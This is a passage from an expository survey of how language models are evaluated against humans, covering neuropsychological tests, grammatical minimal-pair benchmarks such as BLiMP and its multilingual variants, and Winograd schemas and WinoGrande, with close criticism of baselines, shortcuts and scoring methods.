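### NeuroCognition and a fairer human baseline

The models that failed at card sorting were small or came from 2024. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave a version of the task to ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning normally switched on. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, also includes two other psychological tests, and all three have text and picture versions.

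One of the others is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which the participant sees a grid of nine patterns with one missing and works out what belongs there. The other is a spatial working memory test. A token lies hidden in one of several boxes, and the participant opens boxes one at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before. Good players avoid boxes that they know to be empty or used up. The score is

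(tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses).

In the box test, people have to remember which boxes they have opened, while a model receives the full record of earlier moves at every turn because it has no other access to them. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore tested 11 people twice, once from memory and once with the same record on display. With the record, the average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 on the box test and from 0.78 to 0.84 on card sorting. Practice could explain part of the gain if the session with the record came second.

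The card-sorting score depends on how many cards a player needs to get five correct in a row under each rule. Five cards give a score of 1, seven give 0.71, and a rule the player doesn't complete gives 0. In the hard versions, the background colour is a fourth possible rule.

| Card sorting | People, from memory | People, with record | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
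| Text, hard | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Pictures, easy | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Pictures, hard | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In all four versions, GPT-5 did better than people working from memory and worse than people with the record. The gap between GPT-5 and people with the record is small compared with the variation among 11 people, so their performance is best described as about equal. The usual comparison, with people working from memory, would have suggested that the model did better than humans.

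GPT-5's result also shows that the smaller models' failures do not apply to language models in general. But reasoning does not explain the difference, because Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, got only 24% of the easy text cards right. In 73% of the cases where it could, it returned to a rule that the feedback had already excluded.

On the box test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much better with text than with pictures. They made no errors on the hard text version, where the boxes are numbered, but scored 0.63 and 0.79 when they had to locate the boxes in a picture. People working from memory scored 0.89. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when the picture came with a text description. Weaker models often chose positions where there was no box, an error that has nothing to do with memory. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 51 of its 64 guesses on the easy picture version. Haznitrama and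 colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to work with information they already have. This seems too general for the strongest models, since they played the same game perfectly in text.

Scores on Raven's matrices can change greatly with the format. People average 81% on the pictures, according to the creators of the picture set. The text version replaces the patterns with strings of letters, digits and symbols that follow rules such as having an even number of vowels. Nine people got 43% of the text items right when choosing among eight options. GPT-5 scored higher on the text version (54%) than on the pictures (about 28%). The researchers argue that both versions measure the same ability because abstract reasoning does not depend on the medium. That may be true, but people's scores differ so much between the versions that human results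 on the pictures can't serve as the standard for the text. Four models did significantly better on the multiple-choice text items with reasoning switched off.

To find out whether the tests add anything to the standard benchmarks, the researchers first analysed the scores of 156 models on ten such benchmarks. A single factor, a sort of general ability, explained 75% of the variation. Across the ten models they tested themselves, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 benchmarks. They take this as support for their tests and also maintain that the tests measure something distinct. The high correlation makes the second claim harder to defend, because the two averages share about three quarters of their variation. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

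The evidence for distinct abilities has to come from the separate tests. Scores on Raven's pictures were almost uncorrelated with the general average (0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The 0.87 is based on six models, five of which scored between 5% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation falls to about 0.65. Card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks, which is weak and could easily be chance among ten models.

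The human baseline is also limited. The 11 participants were aged 18 to 29, and most had some experience with cognitive tasks, so they are more a check on the procedure than a norm for adults. The researchers also point out that psychologists must revalidate a test for each new population. This caveat applies to the remark in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* that a person with the models' card-sorting scores might have a clinical impairment.

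### Sentence agreement

Unequal test conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", and a second subject and verb, "man" and "holds", come between them. Sentences like this test recursion, the ability to apply a rule to its own output and so place one clause inside another. Many linguists consider recursion a hallmark of human language.

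*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) examined recurrent networks, an older type of model, trained on Italian Wikipedia. Very few of their 1,300 units carried information about singular and plural over a distance. With fewer than four of these units switched off, the networks did no better than chance on plural subjects separated from their verbs by a singular noun. The researchers predicted that in a nested sentence the outer subject would occupy these few units and leave none for the inner subject, provided that other words also separated the inner subject from its verb. They tested this on a network and on Italian speakers, using sentences built from templates. The control sentences had two subject-verb pairs in succession, such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", and differed from the nested ones by a single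 word up to the inner verb. Both the network and the Italian speakers had trouble with the inner verb, but people stayed above chance.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, repeated the test in English on four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a newer architecture. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to the correct and incorrect forms of the verb. In short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". Adding "near the cabinets" after "man" pushed their accuracy below chance. With the singular "man" between two plural nouns, the models consistently favoured the incorrect "hold" rather than guessing.

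The claim "unlike humans" in the title depends on the earlier Italian experiment, so the people and the models worked in different languages. They also worked under different conditions, as Ivanova (2023) describes in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models*, the first version of the advice on good practice. People had received instructions, completed 40 practice trials and got feedback after every answer, while the models saw only bare sentences. Andrew Lampinen therefore tested DeepMind's Chinchilla both on bare sentences and with a prompt that contained example sentences of similar structure. With the examples, its performance improved drastically and exceeded that of people. The model was the same both times, so its size or training cannot explain the improvement.

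Lampinen's result refutes the claim that models of this kind cannot handle such sentences at all, but it does not show that they handle them by recursion. A few examples of the same structure could teach a model that the inner verb always goes with the second noun, a rule that works without any grasp of nesting. Forty practice trials with feedback could teach people the same rule. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues more generally that differences in how a task is framed can hide both real similarities and real differences between people and models. Equal conditions make the comparison fair, but a test that both people and models pass with a shortcut still doesn't measure recursion. New sentences with a third level of nesting, or with the order of the nouns changed, would distinguish recursion from the shortcut.

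Whether people and models have to be tested under equal conditions depends on the purpose. Ivanova suggests that researchers first decide whether human performance is the standard and, if it is not, explain which standard they use instead. An engineer who needs a program to produce correct sentences without examples can fairly count GPT-2's errors as failures, however much practice people would need.

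Lampinen also argues that people do no better than chance on the hard sentences at first and improve only as the experiment goes on. Ivanova treats this claim as speculative. Researchers could easily test it by giving new participants one hard sentence each, without practice or feedback, and comparing their answers with those of a model given only the sentence.

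## Grammar tests: sentences written by linguists and sentences made from templates

Lakretz and colleagues tested agreement by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the right and wrong forms of one verb. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), extended this comparison to much of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each and has become a standard grammar test for language models. Linguists wrote the patterns, and a program filled in the words to make the sentences.

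### From template to score

For each set, a template fixes the order of the phrases in the good and the bad sentence. A script fills the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, labelled for grammar and meaning (such as whether a verb takes an object) so that the script avoids most nonsensical sentences. One template for agreement gives "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Others cover irregular verbs ("Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle"), the formation of questions, and negative polarity items. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" that normally need a negation, a question or something similar nearby, so "The truck has ever tipped over" is wrong.

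Warstadt and colleagues chose templates because they needed many ungrammatical sentences and wanted each pair of sentences to isolate a single contrast. Earlier generated datasets had vocabularies of fewer than 200 words.

A model gets a pair right if

P(good sentence) > P(bad sentence)

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability, and guessing would give 50%. The comparison works only within a pair, because each extra or rare word lowers a sentence's probability, and a long correct sentence can easily be less probable than a short wrong one. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair therefore have the same length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry.

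People checked only 335 of the 67,000 pairs, five from each set. For each set, about 20 native speakers on Amazon's crowd-work platform chose the better sentence in each of the five pairs. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual raters did so in 88.6% of their judgements. Warstadt and colleagues kept a set if the majority chose the intended answer on at least four of its five pairs, and dropped two sets that failed. This check could catch a broken template but would often miss a slightly faulty one. If a fifth of a set's pairs were bad, the set would still pass about 74% of the time.

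GPT-2 scored 81.5% on BLiMP, compared with 88.6% for individual people. Warstadt and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting word sequences, in this case in 3.1 billion words of text. It scored only 61.2%. They concluded that BLiMP probably can't be solved with local word statistics alone.

### Solving the sets without grammar

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to pass the test without using any grammar. They also examined Zorro, a similar collection of 23 sets with simpler words. Philip Huebner and colleagues made Zorro in 2021 for BabyBERTa, a small model they trained on about five million words of speech to and by children.

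One Zorro set tests whether the verb agrees with a subject several words away, as in "the lie on the foot is flat", where "lie" is a noun. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues get 98.4% of the pairs right with a rule that checks only two words, while BabyBERTa got 73%. The rule counts the full stop as a word and accepts a sentence if its second word ends in "s" exactly when the third-last word is "are", "were" or "do". It fails only on irregular plurals such as "feet". An even simpler rule works for BLiMP's set on irregular verbs, where the right sentence is always the shorter one because "broke", for example, has fewer letters than "broken".

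They wrote one rule for each set. They also trained a 5-gram model on the same child speech as BabyBERTa.

| Method | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, one per set | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| BabyBERTa | 78.9% | 60.7% |
| 5-gram model | 63.4% | 50.7% |

In the text of their paper, the 5-gram model scores 78.9% on Zorro, but in their table that is BabyBERTa's score and the 5-gram model's is lower. They use the 78.9% to argue that Zorro is a much weaker test than BLiMP. With the table's figures, the 5-gram model still scores 13 points higher on Zorro than on BLiMP, though Zorro's simpler vocabulary must account for part of the difference.

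The success of the rules is less damaging than it looks, because somebody who knew the answers picked a separate rule for each set. The rules also contradict one another. The shorter sentence is always right in the set on irregular verbs, while the longer one is always right in one of the sets on quantifiers. A language model has to use the same probabilities for all 67 sets, so it can't switch rules between them. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that models use such rules, only that this is hard to rule out.

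Several of BLiMP's sets mirror each other, so a model can't pass them all by simply preferring one word. In one set, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is right and "Brett knew that many waiters find" is wrong. A companion set contains sentences that already have an object, like "Brett knew that many waiters find coins", where "what" would be wrong. A model that simply avoided "what" would pass the second set and fail the first. BabyBERTa showed this pattern, scoring 91% on the set where "that" is right and 29% on the set where "what" is right. Warstadt and colleagues had found the same pattern in their models and warned against drawing conclusions about a construction from a single set.

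The rules do show that the sentences within a set are very uniform. If the third-last word reveals the answer every time, 1,000 pairs are closer to one item in 1,000 wordings than to 1,000 items, much as 30 prompt wordings did not add to Schramm's 16 stories. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the verb directly follows its subject. The other two put another noun in between, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", but the subject is still the first noun, so a model could pass all six sets by making the verb agree with the first noun. In practice, GPT-2 did 22 points worse when another noun intervened, and the hand-written rules barely exceeded chance on those two sets.

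### Whether oddness cancels within a pair

The script sometimes produces implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues accept this because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability should come from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues question whether we can be sure that implausibility and grammar do not interact, citing a 2018 study by Jon Sprouse and colleagues which found that implausible content may sway people even when they choose between two sentences.

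The arithmetic shows how far the defence holds. If the sentences differ in one word, everything before that word is identical and drops out of the comparison. What remains is

log P(good) − log P(bad) = difference at the critical word + difference over all later words

The later words are the same in both sentences, but the model gives them different probabilities because the words before them differ. Warstadt and colleagues illustrate this with "The cats are numerous". Suppose a model wrongly gives "is" a probability of 2% after "The cats" and "are" only 1%. If it then gives "numerous" a probability of 0.1% after "are" but 0.001% after "is", "The cats are numerous" ends up 50 times as probable as "The cats is numerous". The model passes the test because "are numerous" is a familiar phrase, even though it gave the wrong verb a higher probability after "The cats".

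Warstadt and colleagues measured the effect on sets where the critical word can be compared alone. Transformer-XL scored much lower on agreement when the whole sentence counted, so the irrelevant ending often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2 scored higher when the whole sentence counted on pairs about pronouns such as "him" and "himself". The two methods gave similar results when averaged over many sets.

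Odd wording before the critical word can also distort the results, even though it cancels in the formula, because a model may predict the next word less accurately after a strange beginning. The weaker models' accuracy varied with the probability they assigned to the sentences, while GPT-2's varied much less. An overall score for a strong model is probably reliable, but a low score on a single set may reflect how a template ends its sentences.

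### Sentences from a journal and a textbook

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset, a set of sentences that linguists had already written and tested on people. It contains 300 sentence types from the linguistics journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type has eight plausible, hand-written sentences with the same structure but different words, for a total of about 4,150 sentences.

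Large groups of native speakers rated the sentences by magnitude estimation, in which people give each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence. Unlike a choice between two sentences, these ratings show how much better one is than the other, and they allow comparisons between pairs. "John tried to win" averages 1.45 standard deviations above the raters' mean, and "John tried himself to win" averages 0.87 below it.

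The ratings also cast doubt on some of the experts' judgements. The dataset labels "Sarah counted the change accurately" as grammatical and "Sarah accurately counted the change" as ungrammatical, but people rated them almost the same, at 1.23 and 1.21. A test that used the linguist's label as the correct answer would penalise a model for agreeing with ordinary speakers.

BLiMP's templates give it 67,000 minimal pairs, while LI-Adger yields only 2,391. People usually defend templates for their coverage as well as their size, but LI-Adger contains 255 different contrasts and BLiMP only 67. BLiMP could include only contrasts that fit into two sentences of equal length, so it covers the omission of words, for instance, only in a few special cases. Unlike LI-Adger, BLiMP labels every pair by phenomenon, so researchers can easily see where a model fails.

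On LI-Adger, every model that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested fell further short of people than models had on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from just the two before it, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and came close to a larger neural one that had learned from ten million words. They conclude that if good scores made BabyBERTa a plausible model of how children learn language, the trigram model would be equally plausible. The comparison is less even than it sounds. The trigram model had learned from 100 million words, about 20 times as many as BabyBERTa got from child speech. Its score also used a correction that the neural models did not get. This correction, SLOR, removes the effects of word frequency and length:

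SLOR = (log P(sentence) − sum of the log frequencies of its words) / number of words

The neural models were also less consistent than people. The eight sentences of a type share a structure, so someone judging grammar should rate them about equally. Human ratings within a type varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the neural models, whose variation tended to grow with the amount of training text. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are not doing what humans do.

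The measure is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. A sentence's probability depends on how common its words are, and the eight sentences contain different words, so their probabilities would vary even if a model had perfect grammar. The trigram model varied by 0.33 when scored by plain probability, closer to people than any neural model, but by 0.60 when scored by SLOR, more than all of them. The same model can't be both the most and the least human-like, so this difference comes from the measure. LI-Adger is the better material for studying how people judge single sentences, but a sentence's probability is a poor substitute for a model's judgement of it.

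### Later sets mix the methods

Grammar tests for languages other than English mostly combine hand-written sentences with a method for producing more. For BLiMP-NL, a Dutch set from 2025, Michelle Suijkerbuijk and colleagues wrote ten sentence pairs for each grammatical contrast, had GPT-3.5 produce 90 more, and corrected these by hand. At least 30 native speakers rated sentences for each contrast on a seven-point scale.

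McGiff, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Irish-BLiMP*, decided against using language models to write the items because the models are not good enough at Irish to write reliable ones. Three fluent speakers wrote all 1,020 pairs from grammar books, ten for each feature, and at least two people reviewed each pair. The labels follow the official written standard, which matters because Irish has strong dialects. Three native speakers who took the test agreed with the labels 90.1% of the time. Because the pairs were written by hand, the dataset could cover more than a hundred features, whereas an automatic pipeline covering 101 languages had produced just 28 pairs for Irish.

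The best evidence on how generating more test pairs affects their difficulty comes from Romanian. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, wrote 493 usable sentence pairs by hand and had Claude Opus 5.5 generate 6,000 more for the same 50 phenomena. They kept the 5,942 generated pairs on which all human checkers agreed. Two multilingual models, EuroLLM and Salamandra, scored 82% on the hand-written pairs but 91% and 90% on the generated ones. Two models trained specifically on Romanian gained three to four points. The two sets rank 19 models almost identically, so Popa and colleagues call their results similar, but EuroLLM's error rate is 18% on the hand-written pairs and 9% on the generated ones, which is a large difference when measuring how much Romanian a model has mastered.

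This may be because Claude writes more predictable sentences, as Ivanova warned about model-written items in general, or because the demand for full agreement removed the subtler pairs. Giving the generated pairs to the 260 people who judged the hand-written ones would help to separate the two explanations, since a set without the subtler pairs should be easier for people too. The expert-written items also had flaws, and Popa and colleagues left out 20 of the 528 that people saw because of errors or inconsistent answer keys.

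A test written by hand can still miss the right parts of a language. Saetov and Gaynullin (2026) made 1,248 sentence pairs for Tatar, a Turkic language, in *TatBLiMP*. By their own breakdown, only about 26% of the good sentences came from Tatar literature, although they write in the abstract that all of them did. They adapted another 32% from a Turkish set and composed the rest. A program then changed one meaningful part of a word, such as a case ending, and a native speaker approved every pair.

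Most of the list of phenomena also came from the Turkish set, whose makers had followed the English one. The Tatar set has no items on vowel harmony, the rule that the vowels of an ending must match those of the word it attaches to. Saetov and Gaynullin consider this their main limitation, since vowel harmony is among the first things a native speaker notices. They required every wrong form to be a real Tatar word, so that a model could not succeed merely because a string was unfamiliar, and this excluded vowel harmony because violating it always produces a non-word. The same requirement excludes little in English, which has almost no vowel harmony.

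Another option is to start from sentences that people wrote for other purposes. For *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) searched collections of natural sentences in 33 languages for negative polarity items, then broke the grammar by removing or replacing the negation, or by turning a question into a statement. For example, "Have you sent this to congress yet?" became "You have sent this to congress yet". The resulting 12,866 pairs are far more varied than the 7,000 in BLiMP's seven sets on negative polarity items, which are all about the word "ever".

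Using natural sentences did not remove the shortcuts. A 5-gram model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in about two thirds of the pairs, which Güven and colleagues call n-gram solvable. Multilingual language models scored 94.5% on these pairs and 87.7% on the rest. N-gram solvability predicted errors better than any other property Güven and colleagues examined, so they recommend that every grammar benchmark report an n-gram baseline.

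"Solvable" is a slight overstatement, because the 5-gram model would get half the pairs right by chance. It could get two thirds right by solving only about a third and guessing on the rest. The gap between the two groups also shrank as models grew, from 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 2.8 for the largest. On English, all twelve multilingual models scored 98% or more, so English pairs of this kind no longer distinguish between them.

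Altering natural sentences can also introduce errors. Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to audit samples, and the speakers rejected 9.6% of all the pairs they judged and 30% of the English pairs. In English, removing a negation often leaves a sentence that is acceptable under another reading. A third of each sample consisted of the pairs on which models had most strongly preferred the sentence labelled wrong, so the rate for the whole dataset was probably lower. Güven and colleagues then corrected or discarded the rejected pairs. Checking the pairs on which models disagree with the labels takes fewer human judgments to find bad items than checking a random sample, as BLiMP did with five pairs per set.

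### Two verdicts on the same sentences

All these sets compare probabilities or ask a model to choose between two sentences, whereas a linguist normally asks people about one sentence at a time. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, repeatedly asked models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences illustrated constructions that linguists study, including adverb order and clauses placed inside other clauses. On some constructions the models did little better than chance. They often changed their answers when asked again and tended to say "yes" whether or not the sentence was correct. People did better and gave stable answers.

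Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from the same material in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except clauses nested inside each other, where people, judging single sentences, had scored only 47%. The higher a sentence's probability was relative to its partner's, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for two OpenAI models.

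Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the grammaticality labels. Dentella and colleagues had counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of their participants accepted it. They had counted other sentences as errors for using "themselves" for one person, which many speakers find normal. Dentella and colleagues attributed participants' acceptance of such sentences to lapses in performance. Hu and colleagues found that the participants fell into groups, one of which accepted all the sentences with "themselves". This looks more like a difference in usage than carelessness.

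In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. This is a fair objection to the probability results, because choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one alone, and the people in the study were not given that choice. A sentence's probability also depends heavily on its length and words, so a model can prefer the right sentence in every pair and still be unable to sort single sentences into good and bad.

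The original study let models answer freely, while people pressed one of two keys. When Hu and colleagues instead gave models the exact question that people saw, with "C" for correct and "N" for not correct, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then agreed with the answer key more often than people did, while two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, stayed near chance. So the finding of Dentella and colleagues holds for how some models of the time answered questions. It does not show that those models had failed to learn the grammar, because even davinci2 and davinci3 gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones.

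Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models on 390 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 345 from a second grammar test. For a pair such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", they compared the probabilities of the two sentences, asked about each sentence separately ("Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?"), and asked which of the two was better. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the highest accuracy. When asked questions, models that scored above chance did better if they saw both sentences than if they judged one at a time. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the less the answers matched the probabilities.

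Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answers to questions about a piece of grammar do not prove that it lacks that knowledge, because answering also requires the model to report on what it knows. They tested no chat models and gave no worked examples in the prompts, so the gap between what models know and what they can report may be smaller in later systems.

Their point applies to Irish-BLiMP. McGiff and colleagues asked models to choose between sentences labelled A and B. With its reasoning minimized or switched off, GPT-5 got 73.5% right, and 81.1% when given five worked examples. The open-weight models averaged 51%, about chance. McGiff and colleagues scored these models by the probabilities of the letters A and B, although they could have compared the probabilities of the sentences. A model that knows some Irish but is bad at multiple-choice questions would get the same score as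 a model that knows none.

Researchers often can't use the better procedure because a model's provider doesn't supply the word probabilities it requires. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped supplying arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models, which Hu and Levy saw as part of a wider trend. Researchers have to question such models instead, and the answers can still be biased. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) found that larger chat models, too, judged grammatical sentences more accurately than ungrammatical ones. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some current models still lean strongly towards "yes" on yes-or-no questions about logic, and others towards "no". An average can hide this, because a model that always says "yes" scores 50% on a balanced test. The researchers therefore compute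 accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", and use the lower figure.

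## Winograd schemas and other standard benchmarks read as measures of thinking

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ in a single word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The schemas are named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2010 as a test of common sense for machines, and by 2019 a language model was getting 90% of them right. The explanations researchers found for that score apply to most attempts to infer a mental ability from a standard benchmark.

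### Why the trophy seemed to need common sense

Grammar allows "it" to stand for either noun, so the reader needs the outside knowledge that an object won't fit into a container if the object is too big or the container too small. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued in 2012 that a program would need such knowledge to get both sentences right. Other schemas draw on knowledge of people. In one, Bob paid for Charlie's education and Charlie acts as if this never happened. "He" in the next sentence refers to Bob if he is described as hurt, and to Charlie if he is described as ungrateful.

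*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2022), a history of the test, lists the conditions for a valid schema. The two sentences must be nearly identical, contain the same two noun phrases and a pronoun, and read so naturally that people hardly notice the ambiguity. Levesque ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant, and "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text.

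Each sentence of a pair acts as a control for the other. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always choosing the nearer noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong. It therefore scores exactly 50%, while people score above 90%.

Valid Winograd schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at a steady three an hour. One promising candidate was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]", but "foolish mistake" is so common a phrase that a program could choose the right answer by word association. Most researchers use a version of the collection with 273 sentences. In 2016, the best of six programs in a contest scored only 58% on a qualifying round of similar pronoun questions. In 2019, the best score on the 273 sentences rose from 72.5% in May to 90.1% in November.

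### Sentences that word association can solve

*How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic check of whether word association could solve Winograd schemas. People looked for such cases and found 37 sentences, or 13.5% of the set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof without using the rest of the story, because "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees.

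Trichelair and colleagues then tested several systems on the flawed sentences and on the rest. To question a language model, researchers replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and compare the probabilities, in one of two ways:

full score = P(all words of the sentence, with the noun inserted)

partial score = P(words after the noun, given the words up to and including the noun)

The partial score leaves out how common the noun itself is. With the partial score, the largest GPT-2 model in the study got 69.2% of all the sentences right, compared with 64.5% with the full score. The model got 91.9% of the flawed sentences right and 65.7% of the others, so the shortcut clearly helped, but leaving out the flawed sentences lowers its accuracy by only 3.5 points.

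Swapping the names hurt performance more. In 131 sentences, the two candidates can change places and the sentence still makes sense. In one of them, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open. Swapping the names changes the correct answer from Emma to Janie. GPT-2's accuracy on these sentences fell from 67.9% to 61.8% after the swap, and its answer changed as it should in 63% of cases. A combination of 14 smaller language models changed its answer in only 44% of cases, less than the 50% expected from random guessing, and often chose the same name regardless of the rest of the sentence.

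The expert set has too few sentences to reliably rank two programs that are a few points apart, but enough to show that the programs of 2011 scored far below people. Trichelair and colleagues calculated that if ten programs guess at random, the chance that the best of them scores above 55% is more than one in three. Kocijan and colleagues reply that 100 sentences are plenty to distinguish a program that scores 50% from people who score 95%.

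### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to solve both problems with a much larger set and an automatic search for shortcuts. They paid crowd workers 40 cents for each pair of sentences. To keep the workers from repeating themselves, they gave each one a random article from the how-to site WikiHow and told them to use a word from it. The workers wrote about 77,000 sentences. Three other workers checked each sentence, and 68% passed.

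An algorithm called AFLite then looked for patterns that people might miss. It works in four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 6,000 of the sentences, and then discard those sentences.
2. Use RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 sentences into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 embeddings each, and let them guess the answers to the other sentences.
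4. Remove up to 500 of the sentences that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeat until fewer than 500 qualify.

The simple classifiers can't reason about the situation a sentence describes, so if most of them find the answer, the embedding probably contains a cue to it. One sentence that AFLite removed describes a monkey that loved the balls and ignored the blocks because it found "them" exciting. A program can answer correctly just by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. AFLite kept 12,282 sentences, about a quarter of those it examined.

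After training on about 41,000 WinoGrande sentences, including those that the filter had rejected, RoBERTa got 79.1% of the filtered WinoGrande test sentences right. People got 94%. With the same training, RoBERTa got 90.1% of the original Winograd sentences right, 11 points more than on WinoGrande. Some of this difference is by design, because the filter removed sentences that RoBERTa's own embeddings made easy. However, GPT-3, which played no part in the filtering, also scored about 11 points lower on WinoGrande (77.7%) than on the original sentences (88.3%).

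A footnote in *WinoGrande* raises doubts about what the filter achieved. RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered training sentences, but scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 sentences from the unfiltered collection. It must therefore have learned something from the rejected sentences that also works on the filtered test. This could be useful knowledge or a shortcut that survived the filter.

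The filter also removed only one sentence from many pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues write that about a third of the filtered sentences have no partner, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. A sentence without a partner lacks the control that made the original design attractive. The unpaired sentences were also easier. In a later study, a version of RoBERTa got 78.3% of the whole validation set right but only 71.5% of the paired sentences, which implies about 84% of the unpaired ones.

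### The quality of crowd-written items

Many WinoGrande sentences break Levesque's rules or are otherwise flawed. Kocijan and colleagues cite one in which a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because "the tables/tablecloths were square", so the sentence gives away its own answer. In another, two men choose knives over guns for a duel because one weapon "could partially injure them", and it is unclear which. Ivanova also points out typos such as "wit" for "with" and grammatical errors such as "more brighter color". Some sentences rest on doubtful assumptions, for example that a person good at mathematics is likely to be a professor.

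In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) checked all 1,267 sentences of the validation set, which researchers usually report on because the test answers are not public. They judged 82 of them (6.5%) invalid, and one annotator had doubts about another 22. People got a similar share of questions wrong, 6%. Nobody has shown that the questions people got wrong are the invalid ones, but if many of them are, a model can only score much above 94% by agreeing with faulty labels.

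WinoGrande's faults result from how it was made. Davis could throw away a promising schema because of one common phrase, whereas a crowd worker earned three cents for checking a sentence. But the expert-written set had flaws too: 13.5% of its sentences contain a word association, about twice the share that Gevers and colleagues rejected from WinoGrande. The two figures measure different faults, so they don't show that the crowd did better, only that experts' work needs checking too.

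### Scoring pairs and deleting the clues

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, argued that researchers had been scoring the test too generously. If a model picks the trophy in both sentences, ordinary scoring gives it one point out of two, although it has ignored the only word that matters. Elazar and colleagues gave a point only if the model got both sentences right:

pair score = the lower of the two sentence scores

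Someone who guesses each answer at random gets 25% of the pairs.

They also tested whether the model needed the whole sentence. In one control they removed both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The table gives the results for a large RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande.

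| Condition | Winograd sentences | WinoGrande sentences with partners |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, each sentence scored alone | 89.7% | 71.5% |
| Full text, both sentences must be right | 79.4% | 58.5% |
| Nouns removed, both must be right | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the pronoun's clause, both must be right | 33.9% | 22.3% |

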